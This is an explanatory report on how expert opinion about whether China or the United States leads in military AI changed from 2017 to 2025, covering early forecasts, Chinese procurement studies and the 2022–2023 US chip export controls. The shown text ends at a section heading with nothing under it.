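# How expert opinion on whether China or the United States leads in military AI changed, 2017 to 2025

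## What it means to lead in military AI, and how experts judge it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for intelligence analysis, targeting, drones, cyber operations, logistics and command decisions. Between 2017 and 2025, prominent opinion on whether China or the United States was ahead in AI changed twice. In the early years, forecasters such as Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee expected China to catch up with or overtake the United States. After 7 October 2022, when the United States greatly widened its export controls on advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, the usual view became that the United States led. Early in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones, and opinion was unsettled again.

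Much of this opinion was about AI in general, and leading in AI is quite different from leading in military AI. How different depends on what "leading" means.

### Four things a lead can mean

A country can lead in military AI in several ways. It may have the best research and models, a lead usually measured by the model gap, the time by which one country's frontier models (its most capable general-purpose systems) trail the other's. It may have the most compute, the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, needed to train and run models. Its armed forces may be ahead in adoption, having bought, tested and fielded more AI systems and learned to fight with them. Or it may get the greatest effect out of AI in an actual war, which nobody can measure in peacetime.

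A military with better equipment can still lose to one that uses its equipment better. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, many of them with thicker armour and better guns, but lost in six weeks to an army that had put radios in its tanks and concentrated them in armoured divisions. One respondent in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 American practitioners, made a similar point about AI, saying that the military that learns fastest will outperform the rest, "even if the AI itself is slightly worse". Other respondents thought the state of a military's data would matter more than compute or talent. An army whose databases cannot exchange information gets little benefit from a better model.

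The two governments may be trying to lead in different senses. JPMorganChase describes American strategy as focused on building the most capable AI, and Chinese strategy as increasingly focused on deploying AI at scale. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, disputes the assumption that the race has a single finish line. Both sources discuss national strategy as a whole, and the two militaries may not follow the same pattern.

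### What outsiders can see

Both countries keep much of their military AI secret, China more than the United States. Bresnick (2024) wrote in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that it is difficult to form a full picture of where either military stands, "let alone conduct a direct comparison between the two". The US government may also have known little about China's military AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a think tank, urged more intelligence-gathering on it and a net assessment, which is a systematic comparison of the two sides' strengths.

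Analysts therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as procurement records. CSET researchers found, as Bresnick reports, that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, predictive maintenance, navigation and target recognition. A purchasing notice proves that an office wanted something and had money for it, but not that it worked or that any unit trained with it. Parades are even weaker evidence, because a drone on a lorry looks the same whether its software is good or bad.

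Military journals are a richer source. Chinese officers and defence engineers publish a great deal, and Bresnick read 130 of their articles from 2020 to 2022, concentrating on 59 that discussed obstacles. Only 20 of the 59 came from authors at the PLA or its academies. He warns that even those authors may not know of the newest programmes or be free to mention them, and that censorship may have removed some articles. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he treated recommendations for future work as evidence of present weakness. This is reasonable, though a writer may recommend better sensors simply because every army wants them. Authors can also have reasons to overstate China's weakness. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes an author who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up" and who worked for a state-owned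 defence electronics company, which would presumably be paid to help it do so.

Budget comparisons are less reliable than they look. In July 2023, according to Defense One (2023), Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, told Congress that the PLA was spending one to two per cent of its budget on AI and the Pentagon 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. China publishes no such figure, so the Chinese share is an estimate. The tenfold difference in shares also overstates the difference in money. The Pentagon's budget that year was more than three times China's official one, so by these figures China was spending roughly three times as much on military AI.

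That leaves civilian measures, which are plentiful because anyone can test a public model. Futurism, reporting on Stanford University's 2026 review of AI, gives the top American model a lead of 2.7 per cent in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking that rests on users' votes between rival answers. The same review put a year's private investment in AI at $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Neither number tells an analyst whether either navy can find a submarine. Civilian measures can also contradict one another. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, an early study of the PLA's thinking on AI, noted that China had passed the United States in the number of publications on deep learning by 2014. Yet data from LinkedIn, the professional network, showed 850,000 filled AI positions in the United States in early 2017 and 50,000 in China. (LinkedIn had far fewer members in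 China, so that comparison must exaggerate the gap.)

### Who counts as an expert

Prevailing opinion came mostly from technology executives, investors, China analysts and officials. Executives know the models first-hand but know little about the PLA, and they have products to sell. Wang's company had Pentagon contracts when he told Congress that the Pentagon spent too small a share of its budget on AI. Anthropic, an American developer of frontier models, has argued for tighter controls on the compute that reaches Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories are its competitors, though the argument may still be right. What investors say affects the value of their stakes, and someone with money in Chinese start-ups gains when people believe in Chinese AI.

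China analysts read the sources in the original and are the best guides to what the PLA intends. But many work at institutes partly funded by defence money, and their subject matters more when the threat is larger. Officials may have seen secret evidence but cannot show it, and they have budgets to defend, which is easier when there is a foreign rival. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll from spring 2025 in which 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, rising to 53 per cent if another country was thought to be building them.

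These groups are also not independent of one another. One respondent to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues feared that a lack of technical knowledge makes policymakers "overly reliant on industry claims". An official who agrees with an executive about China may therefore be repeating the industry's view rather than offering a separate judgement.

Nobody seems to have surveyed experts systematically on who leads in military AI. Pollsters have asked the American public about AI in general, and Pew Research Center found that 36 per cent thought China more advanced, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. The closest equivalent for experts is a yearly poll by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, which asks strategists about the world ten years ahead. *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) reported that 81 per cent of 288 respondents expected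 the United States to remain the dominant military power and 63 per cent expected it to dominate technological innovation. In *Welcome to 2035* (2025), the figures were 71 and 58 per cent. In *Welcome to 2036* (2026), which had 447 respondents, nearly three-quarters still expected the United States to be the leading military power, but only 47 per cent expected it to lead in technological innovation, against 44 per cent for China. The wording changed from "dominant" to "leading" over the series, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, the latest poll shows that these strategists did not take near-parity in technology to mean near-parity in military power.

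Other polls address the lead only indirectly. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026. Of the respondents, 46 per cent expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI by 2035, while 54 per cent expected dozens. In a poll by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 54 per cent thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The record on the lead itself therefore consists of statements by named people, who often meant different things by "lead", and it cannot show how many experts held each view.

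### China's plan of July 2017

The early forecasts drew on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made it available in English within two weeks. The plan sets goals for three dates.

| By | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with globally advanced levels | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
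| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The goals name no rival and include no verifiable military target. They list defence as one field of application alongside manufacturing, medicine, cities and agriculture. The famous phrase about 2030 is also less definite than it sounds in English. DigiChina translates the adjective before "innovation centre" as "primary" and Kania translates it as "premier", but the Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", which would make the goal much weaker. The plan also lists weaknesses: a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips,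 and far too few leading researchers. Hass and Balin, of the Brookings Institution, count the plan among the causes of American alarm, but they judged China's effort to overtake the United States "more ambition than achievement to date".

The plan's military content is mostly in one short section on military-civil fusion, China's national strategy of moving technology and resources in both directions between the armed forces and civilian firms and universities. Its goals are AI that supports command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and regular channels between research institutes, companies and military units. If fusion works, China would turn a lead in civilian AI into military adoption faster than the United States would, which is why Kania thought it might give the PLA a critical edge. But the goal of setting up regular channels also suggests that contact between these groups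 was not yet regular in 2017.

The PLA uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for a future way of war in which AI is decisive. In Chinese doctrine it follows two earlier stages, mechanization and "informatization", the use of information networks for command and precision strikes. In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up "military intelligentization". Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, reviewed 52 articles that Chinese party, state and military outlets published over the next three years and found that most did not define the term. The writers agreed that data, algorithms and computing power were its foundations, but disagreed about how far machines would eventually replace people. As late as 2024, according to Bresnick, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for this kind of war. Outside analysts therefore have no published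 standard for measuring the PLA's progress towards it.

### Autocracies, democracies and the trouble with two cases

Many judgements about who leads also include a claim about whether autocracies or democracies gain more from AI. Kania's work already contained the case for autocracies. China could draw on massive amounts of data and generous state funding, its companies and universities worked more closely with the military, and the PLA was "likely less constrained by the legal and ethical concerns" that influence American thinking. On this view, an autocratic government can collect whatever data it likes, keep one priority for decades, and field weapons that a democratic public would delay or forbid.

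Each of those steps is open to doubt. Hass and Balin point out that Google and Facebook each had more users than China has people. Most civilian data also has little military use, since pictures of shoppers do not help train a system to recognise a warship's radar. State direction can create an investment boom that then collapses, a risk Hass and Balin list among China's problems. Most of the Chinese writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied wanted people to stay in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level. Officers' publications are weak evidence of what they would do in a war, but they do not support the view that China's military has no scruples about handing decisions to machines.

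The rival hypothesis is that democracies have the advantage. Hass and Balin name education, immigration and investment as the three core American strengths in innovation. One can add open research, which spreads ideas quickly and lets others catch mistakes, though Chinese laboratories read the same papers. Allies contribute technology, data and bases. The argument also counts delegated command as an advantage, because junior officers who may decide for themselves within a commander's general intent can act at once on an AI system's output. A regime that distrusts its officers will want decisions made higher up the chain of command, and may value AI as a way to keep them there. The PLA uses the slogan "five incapables" for weak commanders, including those who cannot judge a situation or reach a decision. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that proposed AI as a remedy, though outsiders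 might expect the PLA to consider it.

Expert opinion is no more settled on the broader question of whether technology is strengthening authoritarianism relative to democracy. *Foreign Affairs* put that question to a pool of specialists, and Democracy Digest's *Is technology strengthening authoritarianism relative to democracy?* prints several of the replies. Larry Diamond of Stanford was certain that it was, while Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that anyone could "calculate the balance sheet with great precision". They were discussing political control and democratic reform, so their answers do not apply to war.

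Comparing China with the United States cannot show whether autocracy or democracy gives a country an advantage in military AI, because the two differ in almost everything else that might matter. China has about four times as many people, while the United States has a much higher income per head and dozens of treaty allies. If China has more data, the reason may be its 1.4 billion people and not one-party rule, since India has as many people and holds elections. If more foreign researchers move to the United States, high salaries and the English language may explain it as well as political freedom does. Separating the effect of regime type from the effects of population, wealth and alliances would require many countries, including poor democracies and rich autocracies, or a country that changed its regime while the other factors stayed the same. Neither China nor the United States changed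 its regime between 2017 and 2025, so the difference between their regimes cannot by itself explain why opinion about which was ahead changed twice in those years.

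## The forecasts of 2017 to 2021 that China would overtake the United States

The best-known forecast that China would overtake the United States began as a summary of China's own AI plan. On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and chair of a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation, described the plan at a conference on AI and security. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said that under the plan China would catch up with the United States in 2020, be "better than us" in 2025 and dominate the AI industries in 2030. His summary overstated the plan's goal for 2025, which was to reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications.

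Schmidt gave his own forecast later, when asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years. He assumed that the American lead would last for those five years while China caught up "extremely quickly", so that the two would then "kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. He was therefore tentatively predicting rough parity in about 2022.

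The press merged Schmidt's summary of the Chinese plan with his own forecast. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* presented the date from his summary as his prediction. The article also quoted his actual forecast, but left out the word "possibly" and his doubt that China could pass the United States so soon. The confusion had started at the event itself, where a State Department official told Schmidt he had said China would be ahead by 2020, and Schmidt did not correct him. More than a year later, Defense One's *China's Rapid AI Development Has Its Limits* (2019), an article about China's weaknesses, repeated the sequence of dates.

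The forecasts spread along with a more general alarm. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding noted in *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (2018) that a Google search for "AI arms race" gave fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. They also quoted the head of an American technology trade group, who called the fear of a Chinese edge "grounded in hysteria".

Very little of Schmidt's talk compared the two armed forces. He said China would use AI for military as well as commercial purposes, which the Chinese had announced themselves. His detailed remarks were complaints about the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Contractors built what the Pentagon asked for, he said, and it had not been asking for AI. Service members spent hours watching screens where nothing happened, or retyped data from one screen into another because the two systems could not exchange it. He wanted the government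 to spend more on research and admit more foreign scientists, and a Chinese timetable helped him make that case.

He also doubted that export limits could protect an American lead. He said that too many people understood the mathematics and that AI had no "fissile material" that a government could constrain. He was answering a question about AI technology in general and did not discuss chips, the input that the 2022 controls would try to constrain.

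### Kai-Fu Lee's argument

Schmidt had given few reasons for his timetable. Kai-Fu Lee gave more in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) and in talks such as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order* (2018). Lee had run Google's business in China and by then headed Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm that invested almost exclusively in China and more in AI than in any other field.

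Lee argued that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was the only real breakthrough in sixty-two years of AI research, and that it was already ten years old. He saw no successor coming, so he expected progress over the next decade to consist of applying deep learning to one industry after another. He thought this work needed many competent engineers more than it needed a few brilliant ones. He guessed that the world had about a thousand "super experts" in AI, with ten in the United States for every one in China, but he thought China would have more of the next hundred thousand experts and far more of the next million.

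These engineers needed data most of all. Lee estimated that Chinese companies had three to four times as many users as American ones, and that each user did three to four times as much by phone, from hiring bicycles to paying taxes. He multiplied the two to get roughly ten times as much data. China also had fiercely competitive entrepreneurs. Lee said in McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence* that its government preferred to release a technology first and make corrections later.

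In the book, he divided AI into four waves and, for each, estimated what share of their combined capability China and the United States each had at the time and would have five years later.

| Wave | Examples | US–China, 2018 | US–China, about 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Advertising, news feeds | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business AI | Loan decisions, fraud detection | 90–10 | 70–30 |
| Perception AI | Face and speech recognition | 40–60 | 20–80 |
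| Autonomous AI | Driverless vehicles, robots | 90–10 | 50–50 |

These are one investor's judgements, not measurements. In the McKinsey interview, Lee put the United States ahead in internet AI, while the book rates the two countries as equal. He expected China to lead in only two of the four waves and to be level in one. He thought it would be well behind in business AI because most Chinese companies had not yet put their records into usable digital form.

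Lee's argument about engineers was weaker than it looked. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019) cites a Tsinghua University count of AI specialists worldwide at the end of 2017. The United States had 5,518 of the top specialists and China had 977, which fits Lee's account. But the United States also led in the whole pool of about 205,000 people, by 28,536 to 18,232, and Lee's argument depended on China leading in this broader group. China was training engineers quickly, so his claim may only have been premature. His argument about data was weak for a different reason. Each additional million examples usually improves a model less than the previous million, so ten times the data does not make a product ten times as good.

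Lee himself identified the premise of the argument most likely to fail, which was that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming. He told the Council that this "may very well be wrong", and that if one did come, the United States would probably lead. That possibility became important once American laboratories had built large language models.

Lee made no claim about war. When an audience member asked about military uses, he answered that anything he said would be "purely speculation" because his firm stayed away from weapons, and he called himself "a novice in this space".

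### Whether consumer data helps an army

Other people applied the argument to war anyway. RAND's *The United States Can Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (2020), a commentary on the military competition, summarised what it called the conventional wisdom. In this view, elite researchers and fast computers had given the United States its advantage until then, but data now mattered more, and China's large population and lax privacy controls would give it a lasting lead in data.

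*Messier than Oil* (2020), from Georgetown's CSET, examined this claim. Its title responds to Lee's line that data is the new oil and China the new Saudi Arabia. The paper argued that comparing the total data two countries produce is close to meaningless. Before a model can learn a particular task, somebody has to store the data for that task digitally, clean it, label it and fit it to the algorithm. The country that does this first gains an advantage only in that application. Military data is also specific to its environment, so the paper saw little prospect of using commercial data, or models trained on it, in military operations. *The Geopolitics of Data*, an article summarising research on this question, notes that a self-driving tank in a landscape full of shell holes would learn nothing useful from the traffic data of civilian cars. It also reports the conclusion that no country had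 a clear advantage in military AI.

Elsa Kania identified part of the difficulty in 2017, writing that the PLA might struggle to collect, manage and share the data its algorithms would need about its own forces and those of its likely opponents. The United States seemed to have a similar problem, judging by the soldiers Schmidt described retyping figures from one screen to another, but it also had years of drone video from real wars.

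The critics' case has exceptions. Schmidt said that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI, trained its software on open-source data because there is always more of it than secret data. Intelligence officers also use speech recognition, translation and face recognition in much the same way as businesses do. Consumer data could therefore help China with surveillance and some intelligence work, but it would help much less with guiding missiles or interpreting sonar. The forecasts rarely distinguished between these uses.

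### What a study of the PLA found

Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, published in the same month as Schmidt's talk, was entirely about military AI. Her conclusions were more guarded than his summary of the plan. She wrote that China still trailed in the most advanced research and that the PLA was in "the early stages of speculation and experimentation". Much of the PLA's enthusiasm came from 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The PLA held high-level seminars on what this implied for command, and some of its strategists reasoned that a machine able to plan at Go might one day help plan a campaign. Others warned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the PLA should choose applications to suit real operational needs.

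Kania gave no date for China to overtake the United States. She thought the United States might keep an edge for the time being but was unlikely to sustain a decisive one. Much would depend on which military adapted its organisation and doctrine to the technology, which she expected to be difficult for the PLA because its senior commanders tended to micromanage and mistrust their subordinates. AI might compensate for poorly trained personnel, or it might make the micromanagement worse. The Pentagon was concentrating on a few immediate projects, such as getting a Maven algorithm into a war zone by the end of 2017, while PLA researchers were exploring a wider range of uses and were particularly interested in war-gaming and command decisions.

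Kania relied mostly on the writings of Chinese officers and engineers, which are better evidence of what the PLA wanted than of what worked. Allen's conversations a year later support her caution. In October 2018, Major General Ding Xiangrong, a senior official of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, described the goal as narrowing the gap with the world's advanced militaries, which suggests that the PLA thought it was behind.

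Allen also reported an idea more worrying for Americans, which Chinese officials called leapfrog development. They reasoned that the United States had invested so much in aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft that it would keep paying for them, while China could buy cheap autonomous weapons that threatened them, such as long-range unmanned submarines. Unlike Lee's argument about data, this one concerns military adoption, and it depends on the PLA being less attached to its old equipment than the Pentagon is. Allen found this plausible because Chinese military spending had tripled in ten years and the PLA already regarded many of its platforms as obsolete. But he was reporting what Chinese officials hoped would happen, and in 2019 nobody could point to a case where it had.

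### The forecast becomes official

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Schmidt made the strongest version of the case in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020). They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security applications of AI. They judged that, on the current trajectory, the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pass it. Schmidt had previously said only that China might reach parity in five years.

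Allison and Schmidt compared the two countries under six headings, none of which covers the armed forces: consumer products, financial markets, publications and patents, international competitions, talent, and the national environment for AI. They reported that WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States 116, and China was graduating three times as many computer scientists. They also described a future war in which AI pilots outfly human ones and swarms of drones might make aircraft carriers obsolete, but this is an argument that AI will matter in war, and it would hold whichever country led. They themselves noted that the two military establishments were "essentially playing catch-up" with private companies.

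The forecasters' closest thing to military evidence was DJI, the Chinese company that held 70 per cent of the world market for drones and supplied the US Army until 2017. Allen had found that all of DJI's flight software came from an office in Palo Alto, California, staffed mainly by Americans, and that American components, mostly chips, made up about 35 per cent of the cost of each drone's parts. DJI's success showed that China could manufacture and sell drones better than anyone else, which matters a good deal in a long war, but it was poor evidence of a lead in AI.

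The disagreement about chips later proved more important. Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to stay ahead in advanced semiconductors for a decade but gave this little weight because "brain power matters more than computing power". Allen thought that, outside military applications, chips were likely to become the main focus of national competition in AI. Advanced research increasingly depended on computing power, and China's best manufacturers were only then introducing a production process that Intel and Samsung had reached in 2014. But Allen also expected Chinese companies to gain an advantage in many AI applications within five years and to narrow the gap in chips.

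On 1 March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up under a 2018 defence bill and which Schmidt chaired, approved its final report. The commissioners wrote in the *Final Report Executive Summary* that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's leader in AI within the next decade if trends did not change. They also called China an "AI peer" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), they wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Their forecast was about AI as a whole rather than military AI specifically, and it was conditional, as Schmidt's had been in 2017.

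Schmidt gave the keynote, co-wrote the Harvard essay and chaired the national commission, so their broad agreement did not represent three independent opinions. The essay also borrowed heavily from Lee, including his comparison with Saudi Arabia and his view that an age of implementation would favour China while a new breakthrough would favour the United States. Allison had toured Beijing's technology district with Lee as his guide. Much of the prevailing opinion therefore came from Schmidt and Lee, one of whom had told an audience that he knew little about war.

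One commissioner, CSET director Jason Matheny, was sceptical of the data argument. He co-wrote a report which concluded, according to CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*, that accounts of China's advantages in AI development and data were greatly exaggerated. Matheny said data was not "a general-purpose resource". CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* lists the American strengths as top talent, research and semiconductors, all of which can take decades to build. Yet the sceptics and the alarmed often recommended the same policy. Matheny and the more alarmed Schmidt both wanted the government to spend more on basic research to keep the American lead.

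### The argument that autocracy has the advantage

Allison and Schmidt thought China's political system was partly why it was catching up. The ruling party wanted to watch 1.4 billion people, so it bought a great deal of surveillance technology, and it had data to give the companies that made it. China's four leading face-recognition firms had access to a government database of citizens' photographs, and one venture capitalist estimated that Chinese firms had a million times as many images as their American competitors. Better data helped the firms make better products, which strengthened the party's control and led it to buy more. The Chinese public put up little resistance. In China, people willing to share personal data for public health and safety outnumbered the unwilling by five to one, while Americans were evenly divided.

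This explains face recognition well, but face recognition was the most favourable example available, and Allison and Schmidt illustrated the cycle without measuring it. Their claim about autocracy's advantage in war was also weaker than it may first appear. They wrote that AI would improve military capabilities on both sides of the Pacific but that it "profoundly strengthens the governance system in only one country", by which they meant that it would help China's government control its population.

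Extending the argument to war means assuming that what companies learn from surveillance reaches the PLA and that the PLA can use it. The first assumption is reasonable. Allen found that China's AI companies often sold nearly identical products to shops and security services. Chinese law also obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, while some American firms were reluctant to work with the Pentagon. The second assumption is much less certain. Kania quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, who predicted that authoritarian regimes would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they regard people as the weak point. But she also expected the PLA to struggle to adopt automation if its commanders refused to give up control.

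Allison and Schmidt also quoted Schmidt's opinion that the Soviet Union "might well have won the Cold War" if it had had the data analysis that Amazon's leaders now use. Allen compared the Soviet Union with China and drew a different lesson. The Soviet Union gave its armed forces priority in using illegally imported chip-making equipment, and its chip industry never became competitive. China used foreign technology to build companies that could sell abroad, and more than half of its AI papers had foreign co-authors. Both countries had one-party rule, so it cannot explain the difference. Allen attributed the difference to markets and access to the rest of the world, which democracies also have.

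## The view after the 2022 chip export controls that the United States was ahead

Two events in the autumn of 2022 changed the evidence. The United States imposed the chip export controls on 7 October, and the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. ChatGPT was a chatbot built on a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

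Kai-Fu Lee had conceded that a new breakthrough would probably favour the United States. Language models may not have been the breakthrough he had in mind, since they were still a form of deep learning, but they undermined most of his case for China. They learned from text, much of it on the public web, so records of what Chinese consumers did on their phones were of little use. Building one also took a strong research team and thousands of expensive chips, whereas Lee's argument had relied on China having many competent engineers to apply known methods.

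### The rule and its thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, gave mainly military reasons for the new rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also mentioned the surveillance of Chinese citizens, but it did not say how well any of these uses worked.

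Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular buyers and uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion made it hard to tell which products would end up with the military, so the new licence requirement covered all of China. The bureau would refuse most applications.

The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The first was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed matters because a large model is trained across thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another. The second was a processing power score of 4,800, which the bureau calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip reaches that score if it performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300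 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, soon had a product that exceeded only one of the two thresholds. Its A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The A800, which it offered to Chinese customers by November 2022, did so at 400, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, and Nvidia said the chip could not "be programmed to exceed" the limit. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100, and DeepSeek later trained models on it. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* pointed out that the 2022 rule had never limited the performance of the individual processors Chinese companies could buy.

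The bureau closed this gap on 17 October 2023. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, it announced that it would drop the data-exchange test and add one for performance density, which is a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimetres. According to CSET, officials probably wanted to lower the processing limit from 4,800 to 1,600 so that nobody could assemble the same power from a larger number of weaker chips, but that change alone would have restricted old chips and ordinary gaming hardware. The new rule therefore restricted data-centre chips that scored at least 4,800, or that scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. It also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips from American cloud providers. CSET called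 it an "open question" how far the controls would slow China's military modernisation.

ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the first rule, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A Chinese lag after that could come from a late start on language models, a shortage of chips, or both. Each also made the other more important, since losing access to the best chips would have hurt China less if AI had still been mostly face recognition and advertising, which need far less compute. However, Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 chips until the autumn of 2023, so a lag that observers found in early 2023 cannot owe much to the controls.

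### American chips in Chinese military purchases

The claim that the PLA itself depended on American chips rests mainly on two CSET studies of Chinese purchasing records from 2020. For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published from late March to early December. Of the 18,354 notices that were public contracts for equipment, 343 (1.9 per cent) concerned AI or autonomy. They estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military.

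Most of the 273 suppliers were private companies founded after 2010, and American export controls or sanctions named only 8 per cent of them. This was good evidence for the bureau's argument that controls on named buyers were ineffective. It also suggests that military-civil fusion was working better by 2020 than the 2017 plan implied.

The counts are inexact. The researchers searched for words such as "intelligent", "automatic" and "unmanned", so some of what they found may have contained little AI. But about a quarter of the notices were confidential or secret, and those are the most likely to concern the PLA's best systems.

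The second study, CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022), identified 97 AI chips in 24 of the contracts. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, designed nearly all of them, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea made them. CSET found no public order for a high-end AI chip designed by a Chinese company such as Huawei's HiSilicon. Probably none of the 97 had needed an export licence, and none of the seven vendors was on an American list of restricted buyers. The researchers recommended controls based on a chip's technical features, adopted with the agreement of allies. The bureau introduced controls of this kind that October, but acted alone.

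Ninety-seven chips are enough to show where the PLA's suppliers were buying, but laboratories were using thousands to train a single frontier model. Some of the 97 were reprogrammable chips, which engineers also use for signal processing unrelated to language models. And a military that buys American chips when they are cheap and legal might manage with worse ones if it had to. The preference for American chips did last, though. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports robust evidence against Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that the Chinese military does not want his company's products.

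### Who now put the United States ahead

The most detailed case for an American lead was about language models. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) wrote that China trailed by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that the country's models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. The three also examined the models that had caused alarm, including WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2021. It had ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count, and more parameters do not by themselves make a model better. The search company Baidu showed only recorded examples when it launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT.

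Toner and her co-authors thought chips partly explained the lag. Among the Chinese language models they studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese ones. One of the three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have used much less compute than good practice recommends. WuDao and PanGu-α both came out in 2021, so the lag began before the 2022 controls.

They were arguing against people who opposed regulating AI for fear that China would race ahead, so it helped their case to describe China as weak, much as it had helped Eric Schmidt's in 2017 to describe it as strong. They made no claim about the PLA.

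Schmidt had changed his mind by May 2024. He said in an interview reported in *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok* (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024) that the United States was "two or three years probably" ahead of China, "which in my world is an eternity". He added that China was short of semiconductors but ready to win if it could get the hardware. In 2017 he had doubted that any ingredient of AI was scarce enough for a government to control. He was again speaking of AI in general, and the only evidence he gave was the shortage of chips.

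Paul Scharre of CNAS, who wrote *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), focused more on military power and treated chips as a large advantage that the United States could still waste. According to *Foreign Policy*, he compared the contest over AI with the nuclear race because both involved a sprint for scarce materials, which for AI are those used in computing hardware. Taiwan made nearly 90 per cent of the world's high-end chips. The title of his *Foreign Affairs* essay, *America Can Win the AI Race* (2023), presented victory as possible rather than certain. The essay's opening example was the industrialisation of Europe, which turned economic strength into military strength over several decades. In *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China* (2023), Scharre called cutting all ties with China a weak strategy.

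By 2024, the usual measure of national strength in AI had moved from data and engineers to compute and the best language model. Neither compute nor the best model measures how widely a military has adopted AI. Their link to military use was an assumption, which the bureau made explicit in 2023 when it wrote of frontier models with "the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications", including target recognition and the guidance of hypersonic weapons. A language model may well help a headquarters digest intelligence reports, but the software that recognises a tank in drone footage is usually far smaller and can run on chips well below the American limits.

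### What Chinese defence writers thought

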